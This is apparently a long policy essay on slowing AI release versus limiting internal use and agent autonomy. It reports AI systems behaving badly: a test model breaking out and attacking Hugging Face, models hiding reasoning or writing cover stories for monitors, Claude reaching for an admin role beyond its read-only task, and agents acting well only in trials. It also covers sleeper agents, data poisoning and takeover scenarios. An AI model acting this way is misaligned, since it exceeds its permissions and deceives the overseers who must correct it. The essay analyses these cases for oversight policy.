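The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into managing how AI is used, rather than limiting its public release. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that its benefits and harms arise when people use it. They therefore think policy should address deployment and make society more resilient, and leave development alone. By deployment they mean, for example, a hospital adopting a diagnostic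 tool, more than a company putting a model on sale. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would rather strengthen email defences than rely on the model to refuse.

Narayanan defended this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra. He thinks the outside world limits the speed of AI development. An agent that books travel has to learn from failures in real organisations, where mistakes are costly and few people want to be test subjects. He also thinks many safety measures make the world more fragile. If a rule keeps all dangerous models out of circulation and then fails, people face a very strong model without having dealt with weaker ones. If weak models spread first, defences can grow along with them, which he compares to an immune system.

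He accepts that some defences are weak, especially those against pandemics, but he would rather screen the materials needed to make a pathogen than pause AI. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He said he could then see a case for some kind of pause, provided the evidence was strong and open models were not competitive with the frontier. If only closed models were paused, open models, which lag by three to seven months, would soon catch up.

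Cotra's main reply is that the effects of AI may come late and all at once. Companies might use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so the rest of the world would see little effect until a very capable system emerged. The slow adoption that reassures Narayanan would not help much then, because criminals would adopt the system faster than careful hospitals and law firms. Cotra also doubts that defenders can rely on AI to restrain other AI, since misaligned systems might cooperate with each other.

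Cotra imagined seeing inside the companies and finding that AI systems were quickly gaining authority there, leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that this would help settle the matter, calling it "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, which is a step in that direction, although people still supervise the work.

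The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the essay, because the harm came from an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running a test is also a use of AI. Rules for deployment would then have to cover what happens inside a laboratory, so policy would no longer leave development alone. Narayanan may not mind that much, since he told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape, and he strongly supported making companies reveal how they use AI internally.

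### The case for early and gradual release

Some people who expect very fast progress also want early release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues that society learns what AI can do mainly by using it. Wide release also lets more people build defences, gives safety researchers better systems to study, and prevents the strongest AI from being available only to a few. Giving access only to selected partners probably loses most of these benefits, since it does little for public awareness.

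The post accepts that delay reduces misuse in the near term, but finds the balance unclear over one to five years, because defenders who have worked with each generation are better prepared for the next. A company could try to keep its public models permanently well behind its internal ones so that defenders had the advantage, but this would be very expensive and take unusual discipline. If the company gave in and released several generations of progress at once, society would face the kind of jump that Narayanan fears.

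The right delay may also depend on the kind of danger. AI probably helps attackers more in biology than in cybersecurity, but a developer can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting many defenders. In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same skills as attackers, so refusals would hurt more of them.

On these grounds, the post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for withholding a model, since one that can break into every major operating system could do enormous damage without causing a global catastrophe. Six months of repairs before release seem worthwhile. Releasing the model with its most dangerous uses blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, looks like a better compromise. The public can then learn from most of what the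 model does, though it learns least about the abilities that caused the concern.

According to the post, the main drawback of early release is that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own AI research, and the main drawback of delay is that a company may privately keep developing stronger models in the meantime.

### What a release gate cannot catch

In January 2025, METR criticised safety policies that centre on testing before public release. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people who buy them, but it comes too late to address the dangers a powerful model can pose to the public while it is still inside the company. Employees could misuse the model in secret. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, possibly even during training.

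The US review can begin after a developer's staff have started using a model. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, the 30 days before the partners got access on 7 April would have begun on 8 March. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 12 days.

OpenAI's experience counts even more strongly against release gates. After the Hugging Face attack, the company concluded that the safeguards it applied to customers' use would have prevented it, but the test had run without them. OpenAI later built a simulation of the same kind of test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, again without those safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. OpenAI had tested Sol for weeks, and the government had cleared it for sale.

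METR recommends that companies act earlier by forecasting what a model will be able to do before they train it, testing it for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and monitoring its use inside the company. It also recommends that they publish their rules for these decisions and protect employees who report violations. OpenAI adopted part of this in September 2026, when it began requiring new models of Astra's class to pass an alignment check before staff can use them.

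METR still considers testing before release necessary. But a model can be stolen as soon as it exists, and delaying or withdrawing its release does not remove that danger. Fable 5's weights could still have been stolen during the 19 days when no customer could use the model.

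## What happens to development when only release is slowed

A rule that slows only the release of AI models delays what outsiders see, but companies can continue their research and use the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview when customers could not. Some critics argue that such a rule also causes capability to grow quickly inside a few companies while everyone else judges AI by older models.

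That argument contains two claims. The first is that a delay hides a surge that would have happened anyway, and there is a good case for this. The second is that a delay speeds up development itself, which depends on money and chips, and the effect is probably small.

### The argument against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* sets out the argument in the most detail. The paper considers two disasters: a takeover by AI systems with goals that nobody intended, and a seizure of power by one person or a small group with AI's help. The author describes the path to either as a cycle. A company uses a model for AI research, and the model helps build a stronger one, which the company releases. If the stronger model has the desire and ability to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it for research, and the cycle repeats.

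Since the disaster in this story follows a release, release looks like the natural place for a check. The author rejects this on three premises:

1. The model that automates AI research determines the goals of its successors.
2. Delaying release widens the internal-public gap, which leaves society less able to understand AI and puts the strongest models in fewer hands.
3. Once a model capable of taking over is ready for release, it is probably too late to stop it.

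The author therefore recommends, tentatively, that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a research model shapes its successors. If people still control what goes into each new model, delaying its release gives them time to test it and correct any faults they find. But if a misaligned model has written the training data, the code and the tests, people are checking its successor with tools that model built. The author illustrates this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after a check would have had to happen to prevent it.

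The evidence for this premise is indirect. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites experiments from 2024 that produced "sleeper agents", models that pass every safety test but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. In a 2023 study, researchers could manipulate a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. In these cases people planted the bad behaviour on purpose, so the experiments show that it can be planted but not whether a research model would plant it. The premise also assumes full automation, which Anthropic has not reached.

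The author gives four reasons why a check at release would fail against a model capable of taking over. The model might pretend to be safe. It might outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competitors might be so close, and the model so useful, that the company releases it anyway. The model might also escape, or a thief might copy its weights and release it. Weaker versions of some of these problems have already appeared. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Her sources are anonymous, and nobody has tested a release check against a model that could actually take over.

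One reader of the post asked why it concentrates on takeover after release, when a model inside the company seems more dangerous. The author thinks a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside the company than after a typical public release. If the reader is right, a check at release is even less useful than the post suggests.

Of the three premises, the widening gap has the best evidence. It is also why, in this argument, delaying release does harm rather than merely failing to prevent a takeover.

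### Apollo Research on undetected acceleration

The worry about an invisible surge is older than the release delays of 2026. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) studied what could happen if companies kept their best systems to themselves. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They point out that for about a decade, people could follow AI progress from public information and extrapolate it reasonably well, which gave governments some chance to prepare. Automated research threatens this because it speeds up progress while the systems that would reveal that progress stay inside the company.

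They imagine a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They expect that, without good detection and monitoring, the resulting runaway progress would be fast and go unnoticed, leaving society little time to respond.

The company's own staff might not notice the danger either. Stix and colleagues describe how a *scheming* system, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, could gain more computing power and access while doing useful research. An internal system might also have permission to change the training or oversight of its successors. The company has less commercial reason to protect staff from a model than to protect customers. Stix and colleagues presented much of this as speculation in 2025, because companies published so little about internal use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported a warning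 from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test without such safeguards.

Anthropic's acceleration is a partial test of the prediction. Outsiders did learn of it, but METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to make its estimate, and Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised many people, including some at METR. Still, much of the acceleration was already visible in public models. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times before Anthropic's index included the recent internal models, and about 1.9 times after. The internal models mattered more for ruling out the theory that the speed-up came in a single jump at Mythos Preview. Outsiders could therefore see roughly how large the acceleration was, but much less of how it unfolded or what caused it.

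### How the gap grows

A constant delay does not slow the public's progress at all. Suppose customers receive every model *D* months after the staff do. The public's curve of capability is then the company's own curve moved *D* months to the right, and it rises just as steeply. If the frontier gains *v* points a month on some index, the internal-public gap is

gap = v × D

If the frontier gains one unit of capability a month, a four-month release delay creates a gap of four units between the models a company has developed and those it has released. If development doubles in speed, the gap grows to eight units, although the company has not changed its release policy. Customers will also notice the faster pace, four months after it begins.

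A lengthening delay can also hide the pace of development. Suppose the frontier already gains two units a month and the company lengthens its release delay from four months to ten over the course of a year. The frontier advances by 24 units that year, while the public's best model advances by 12, which is the old pace. People outside the company would see nothing unusual. If the company then released its newest model, the public's best model would advance by 20 units at once.

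| Frontier's gain per month | Delay | Public's gain per month | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 months | 1 unit | 4 units |
| 2 units | 4 months | 2 units | 8 units |
| 2 units | Grows from 4 to 10 months in a year | 1 unit | 20 units |

On measures that grow by doubling, faster development widens the gap between internal and released models, as it does with waiting periods. With a four-month release delay, halving the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises the internal model's lead from a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

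In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to measure the gap at Anthropic between the best public model and the best model that most employees could use, day by day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's index, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market. Since the index was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, the same delays at the old pace would have left a gap of about 2.6 points (5 / 1.9). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from faster development, and release policy alone could not have prevented that part except by shortening the delay.

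Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to also wait longer before releasing models. A release takes a great deal of work that contributes nothing to AI research: classifiers, product design, arrangements with cloud providers, legal review, and extra training in skills such as making slides. As models start to replace whole jobs, each release may also provoke the public and the government, while internal research attracts less attention. Delaney and Acharya (2025) raised a competitive reason, asking why a company would sell rivals a tool that speeds up its own research.

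Mills reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. If the companies did this, the delay in the formula would grow by a month every month, and public progress would stop. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There is little historical evidence that delays are getting longer, however. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

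Releasing a model also closes less of the gap than the index suggests. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. A customer with the same model could not run as many research agents as the company can.

### Could unused chips speed up research?

Delaying a release hides progress, but it could also speed progress up if customers used fewer chips and the company gave the spare ones to its researchers.

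Patel takes figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, which *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces. The firm estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude, and that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. These are an investor's estimates, but they are good enough for an illustration.

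Customers use 30 of every 100 units of the company's compute. If customers account for two thirds of Claude use, the company's own use takes another 15 units, leaving 55 for training and experiments. Research therefore has 70 units, including the company's own use of Claude.

A delay in releasing the next model would not free all 30 customer units, because most customers would carry on with the old model. Suppose a third of their use moves to a competitor. Research compute rises from 70 to 80. If progress goes with the square root of research compute, as in the earlier example of compute shares, it speeds up by a factor of

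√(80 / 70) ≈ 1.07

Even if the company stopped serving customers altogether, the factor would only be √(100 / 70), or about 1.2, because the company already uses most of its chips itself. If progress were proportional to compute, the two factors would be 1.14 and 1.43.

Lost sales have the opposite effect. Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for compute, compute improves the models, and better models bring in more revenue. By his count, the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Suppose the company's total compute would triple in a year with normal sales but only double if it held back its new models.

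| Research compute | Now | In a year, if total compute triples | In a year, if it only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sells its newest models | 70 | 210 | 140 |
| Company holds back and loses a third of customer use | 80 | 240 | 160 |
| Company serves no customers | 100 | 300 | 200 |

After a year, the company that kept selling has 210 units for research and the one that held back has 160. By the square-root rule, the second company progresses about 13% more slowly than the first. If investors had replaced all its lost revenue, the second company would have 240 units and progress about 7% faster than the first.

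Timing matters as much as the totals. If growth were smooth, the company that holds back would lose its advantage after about four months. In practice, companies order chips and electricity well in advance, so the spare compute would help at once, while the lost revenue might not hurt until a year or two later. A short delay could therefore speed up research slightly, while a long one would probably slow it down unless someone else funded it. Either effect is small compared with the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. Any hidden surge would come almost entirely from automated research rather than from the chips freed by a delay.

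### Scarce compute and impatient investors

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, a reply to forecasts such as *AI 2027*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that very fast AI progress would slow itself down, much as a body regulates its temperature. He gives three reasons. A company that quickly multiplies its staff and customers may lose the culture that made it inventive, though he considers this the weakest of the three. Customers also compete with researchers for compute. Finally, a frightened public demands a crackdown, and the more suddenly AI arrives, the stronger that demand is.

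Serving customers and training new models compete for compute because chip factories and power supplies take so long to build that the compute available in any year depends mostly on decisions made well before. If AI suddenly becomes much more valuable, more people want to run it, the price of renting chips rises, and an AI company has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. In Leicht's example, if an agent can work coherently for twice as long and people use it twice as much, it needs four times the compute. A threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model would not keep up with that. Leicht doubts that a government could avoid the choice by taking over the company, since an army with very good AI would want to use it as well as improve it.

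All three pressures depend on people outside AI companies getting the technology. A company that withholds its best model avoids the rush of customers and most of the public alarm, so delaying release would weaken the pressures that Leicht expects to slow development. He recognizes this possibility, but argues that AI companies will soon need investments as large as a sizeable part of a major country's GDP. Nobody will keep paying on that scale without proof that AI works in the real world, which requires deployment at scale. He doesn't think a few secret military projects would be enough.

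The evidence since then is mixed. The letter's figures suggest that Anthropic's own use of Claude grew much faster than its customers' use during 2026, so customers have not crowded out the company's researchers. But no frontier company has shown that it can pay for such growth without customers.

A company can also show investors what its model can do without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. According to Mills, some people think companies could keep frontier models to themselves and sell access through products for business, science and mathematics, which would bring in revenue without giving the public direct access to the models. Patel expects that the leading companies will eventually not need customers to fund their research, because the first to reach superintelligence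 would earn far more than it could by selling today's models.

Leicht's brake is therefore likely to work if release is delayed by several years, but much less likely to work if the delay is only several months. He acknowledged that AI might speed up research enough to escape the cycle, but he was sceptical, partly because many companies with good engineers had made no great advances. METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic is now evidence against that scepticism. Compute could still become the constraint later, in which case the mechanism he described would take effect, but not as soon as he expected.

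### Does general capability need customers?

A model may be unable to learn most jobs inside a data centre, which would also limit the hidden surge. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

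Reed starts from the idea that models become good at what they practise. Software is convenient for them to learn because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet contains an enormous amount of it. Most other work leaves no such record. People have written plenty about how to negotiate or run a company, but very little that records each step and how it turned out. Learning from this writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. A more efficient learning method would not help much, because it would still need some relevant data.

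A company might try to simulate the missing experience, but Reed has two objections. First, tests run entirely inside a data centre cannot show whether a system is really improving or only getting better at those tests. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Second, some information does not exist until people act, so no simulator can contain it. For example, nobody knows what millions of customers will want from a new product until someone offers it to them.

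One objection is that the automated researchers might invent a system that learns new jobs as quickly as people do. It could then be released without knowing those jobs and learn them within days. Reed replies that researchers would first need a wide range of real problems to develop and compare such learning methods.

If Reed is right, a company that delayed release would learn more slowly, since its newest model would get less practice with real customers. The delay would then limit general capability, and any secret surge in capability would be narrow. Reed concludes that policymakers may be focusing too much on internal use. He also warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, which they should discount heavily.

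The measured acceleration does not refute Reed. Lorica observes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the findings carry over to more complicated work. Patel describes a company that neglects slides and animated videos to concentrate on AI research, which fits Reed's picture of lopsided progress.

But a narrow surge could still be dangerous. In programming and computer security, a machine can often check quickly whether an attempt succeeded, so a model can practise without customers. Many AI experiments also produce a score quickly, though a good score does not always mean a good model. A system that was superhuman at research and at breaking into computers, but poor at running a shop, could still escape from a company or help build a misaligned successor. Reed's argument bears more on how soon such a system could run an economy or win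 a war than on whether it could get out of control.

A delay of a few months would also cut off less practice than his argument requires, because customers keep using the previous model, partners may already have the new one, and the company's own staff use it every day. An adequate test of his theory would require a company to stop releasing models for a long time.

### What a release gives to competitors

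Early release allows more misuse in the short term, but *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the help it gives competitors may be a larger downside. Competitors can use a public model for their own AI research or distil it. Both bring dangerous capabilities closer and shrink the leader's lead, which the leader might otherwise use to work on safety. The paper's guess is that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, but it does not calculate either.

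The two routes help different competitors. A company that rents the new model for research gains only the difference between that model and the best one it could already use. That difference is usually modest for the leading American developers. A company with weak models of its own gains more, but it could already rent the previous public model.

Distillation helps most when a competitor is far behind and has a lot to copy. Raschka calculated that open models are three months behind the best public ones. If that is right and companies release models four months after their own staff get them, open models are about seven months behind the internal frontier. Cutting the release delay to one month could reduce that gap to four months. This estimate overstates the effect because it assumes that open developers always stay three months behind whatever they can copy, when they also do their own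 research. Still, an earlier release would give some benefit to every developer that trains on the model's answers.

Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, and Patel thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse such work. Refusals would make the models less useful to competitors as research assistants. They would do much less to prevent distillation, because competitors can train their own models on answers to ordinary questions about mathematics and programming, which the public models would still answer.

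Withholding a model creates a security risk, because a thief gains more by stealing it the further it is ahead of public models. A foreign government that wants the strongest AI can wait for a public model and copy what it can, or it can steal the internal one. Delaney and Acharya note that only theft would put it at the frontier immediately.

Delaying release might also be politically useful if it led to limits on internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this quite possible and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. The export controls on Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so they may have delayed some internal use. Other rules apply mainly when a model reaches the public. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a report on a frontier model's catastrophic risks before releasing the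 model.

The author has similar doubts about making developers liable for serious harm. Liability might delay releases without affecting internal use, on the theory that internal use doesn't directly harm outsiders. A few weeks after the author wrote this, an internal test at OpenAI led to a break-in at Hugging Face, so liability could reach at least one kind of internal use.

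## Limits on the autonomy and authority of AI agents

A limit on what AI agents may do applies wherever a model runs, so it can cover internal use that a rule about public release misses. Developers could keep training and selling stronger models, but agents running on them would have to check with a person more often or have less access.

Limiting an agent's autonomy only makes sense if people can set it separately from the agent's capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that this is possible. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. By this definition, a very capable agent that must consult somebody before each action has less autonomy than a less capable one that works through a simple, well-defined task alone.

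### One agent at five levels

Graded scales of automation date to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

Each level is named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single research agent, which has the same model and tools at every level and is given the same request for a report on generative AI in the United States.

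| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and does the research | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking about sources and direction | Comments, pauses it or requests changes |
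| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off switch |

The change in the user's role from consultant (level 3) to approver (level 4) probably matters most for pacing. A level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation.

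In this scheme the user can also be another AI agent, so a laboratory could run a hierarchy of agents that consult one another at every step without involving a person. A rule meant to keep people involved would have to specify that the user is human.

Zheng and colleagues developed a scheme at ExxonMobil that scores an AI system's capability and permission separately. The capability scale runs from a simple tool to a system that could manage a plant. Reviewers then choose a permission level no higher than the capability rating, based on how much damage the system could do, whether people could undo it and who would answer for it. The permission levels are nicknamed for the human's role: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay within the first three levels.

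Their data engineering agent could pursue a goal unsupervised, but it works at the "eyes on" level because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. A second agent helps oil and gas field engineers, who have about 20,000 written reports a year to review. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone.

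### Access, money and the power to commit others

The distinction between autonomy and authority resembles the one Feng and colleagues draw between autonomy and *agency*, which in their scheme depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. Authority also includes money and the power to commit other people, for example by signing a contract.

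A purchasing agent could run at any of these settings without a change of model:

| What the company lets the agent do | Autonomy | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers' prices overnight and write a report | High | Low |
| Place a $2 million order once a manager has approved it | Low | High |
| Reorder supplies alone, up to $50 an order | High | Modest |
| Negotiate and sign annual contracts alone | High | High |

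In the third setting, the most the company can lose is the spending limit per order multiplied by the number of orders a day and the number of days until someone notices. With a $50 limit, a faulty agent that places 200 orders a day for three days could lose up to $30,000 (50 × 200 × 3). Checking every day would limit the loss to $10,000, as would a total budget of that amount. Unlike the daily check, the budget works even if nobody is paying attention.

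Limits on authority can fail because an agent with enough access can sometimes obtain more, and might then be able to change the limits themselves, such as a cap on its spending. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked it.

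### Raising permissions in steps

A company or regulator can use these settings to pace autonomy by giving an agent few permissions at first and adding more over time. The simplest way is a fixed schedule, such as six months of advice only, followed by six months of reversible actions. Everyone affected knows what is coming and has time to prepare. The drawback is that the agent gets more authority merely because time has passed.

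The alternative is to raise permissions on evidence. Rare errors take many actions to show up, as in trials before release. If people have checked *n* actions and found no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about

3 / n

The amount of evidence needed therefore rises with the stakes. The table assumes that people check 1,000 actions a day.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Actions needed without a serious error | Days needed |
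|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 |

An agent that tidies files could get more freedom within days, while one that moves patients' medication or large sums of money would wait most of a year. Reversible work can come first because people can tolerate a higher error rate when they can undo the errors. Zheng and colleagues also make autonomy depend on reversibility. Their data agent could begin by recommending repairs, make them itself once the company could reliably reverse them, and return to recommending if conditions got worse. In the oil fields, they would consider more freedom only for particular tasks that are reversible and that software can verify.

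When an agent's model is replaced, the old model's record may not apply to the new one. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings can invalidate the certificate, though renewal would be quicker after a small change. If a company replaced its model every 60 days and restarted the count each time, it would never record more than 60,000 actions per model, enough to support an error rate of 1 in 20,000. Fast development would then automatically limit what agents were permitted to do. Companies would press hard to carry the old record over to the new model, with some justification in the case of minor updates.

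All this assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. An agent that can tell a trial from real use could behave perfectly in trials and misuse its freedom later. A less sinister version of this problem occurred at Anthropic, where staff gave Mythos Preview wider permissions after reliable early use and it still caused serious incidents.

### How human decisions slow research

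Inside a laboratory, a limit on autonomy can also slow the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Suppose a rule reserves a share *h* of the work for people, measured by how much of the time it took before agents arrived. Agents do the rest *s* times faster than people did. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

As the agents get faster, the second part of the sum shrinks towards zero but the first part stays the same, so the total speed-up can never exceed 1/h.

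| Share reserved for people | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

If a quarter of the work is reserved for people, making the agents another ten times faster raises the total speed by only about a quarter. A rule like this would prevent the runaway growth in the earlier model, because research labour could no longer multiply without limit.

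It might also take effect soon. Cotra estimated that AI had already raised research labour at Anthropic about tenfold. Reserving 25% of the work would limit the increase to fourfold. If labour and experiments count equally, as in the earlier examples, algorithms would improve more slowly by a factor of √(10 / 4), or about 1.6.

The ceiling holds only if the same number of people do the reserved work at their old speed. A company could double it by employing twice as many people, as long as they could divide the work. The ceiling would also double if agents prepared a clear summary for every decision and people could then decide in half the time. Or the company could choose projects that need fewer decisions.

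A rule would probably have to name the decisions that people must make, such as which problems to work on, whether to start a large training run and what permissions the next model gets. These decisions are the most worth keeping in human hands, but they may never have taken much time, so reserving them for people might not slow AI development much. If they made up 5% of the original work, automating the rest could still make the work up to 20 times faster.

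Waiting for a person's decision can delay research more than the work of making it. If an agent works for an hour and then waits four hours for a decision, because people have meetings and go home at night, each cycle lasts five hours. Making the agent ten times faster only shortens the cycle to 4.1 hours, so the project moves just 1.2 times as fast. A company can reduce this delay by employing night shifts or running many projects at once, but it can't easily remove the delay when each experiment depends on the last.

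### How long agents run, and how often people step in

The best public data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew much faster than the median. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were learning to trust models with freedom the models could already handle.

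People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely stopped checking each step and started watching for problems. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

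Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, though Anthropic considers that an upper limit because its classifier sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can test and undo most things, so the irreversible share may rise as agents move into finance or medicine.

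In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours of use a week. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Until August, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic then made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. At the end of October, the company began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps. The February figures therefore understate how much freedom agents have today.

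### When approval becomes a formality

The strongest objection to a limit on autonomy is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its real subject. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command.

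Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after more than 50 requests.

The published counts also show that human review would add little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people refused only six of those it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

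The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may take more care with their own company's database. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions. The result is still lopsided enough that a law requiring a person to approve every action looks like a bad idea. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval fails, but points out that auto mode would still miss 11% of dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

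Careless approval also undermines both forms of pacing. If people notice only one serious error in seven, they need a clean record about seven times as long before raising an agent's permissions. In research, if reviewers cut their time from 10% of the time the original work took to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100-fold, even though a person still approves every decision. People can gradually lose influence this way without deciding to give it up.

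Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored user by gradually leading up to a risky request. They also question safety rules that treat an agent as less dangerous because it needs help, since an agent that needs only one click to complete a task is about as dangerous as one that needs no help.

People do better when they review larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read plans, though a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. A sensible limit would therefore require human judgement rarely, when there is a substantial decision to make, and leave routine commands to automatic checks and access restrictions. Anthropic likewise argues against making people approve every action, and wants them to be able to monitor an agent and step in.

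### Keeping AI from acting alone

Some researchers want limits that go well beyond step-by-step permissions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to avoid combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. He sets out the alternative, "tool AI", in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*.

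Systems with only one of the properties worry him least. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo excels at one task and is easy to control. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would take serious effort to manage. He would prevent developers from building systems that have all three in full. He would also limit computing power, so his plan partly limits capability.

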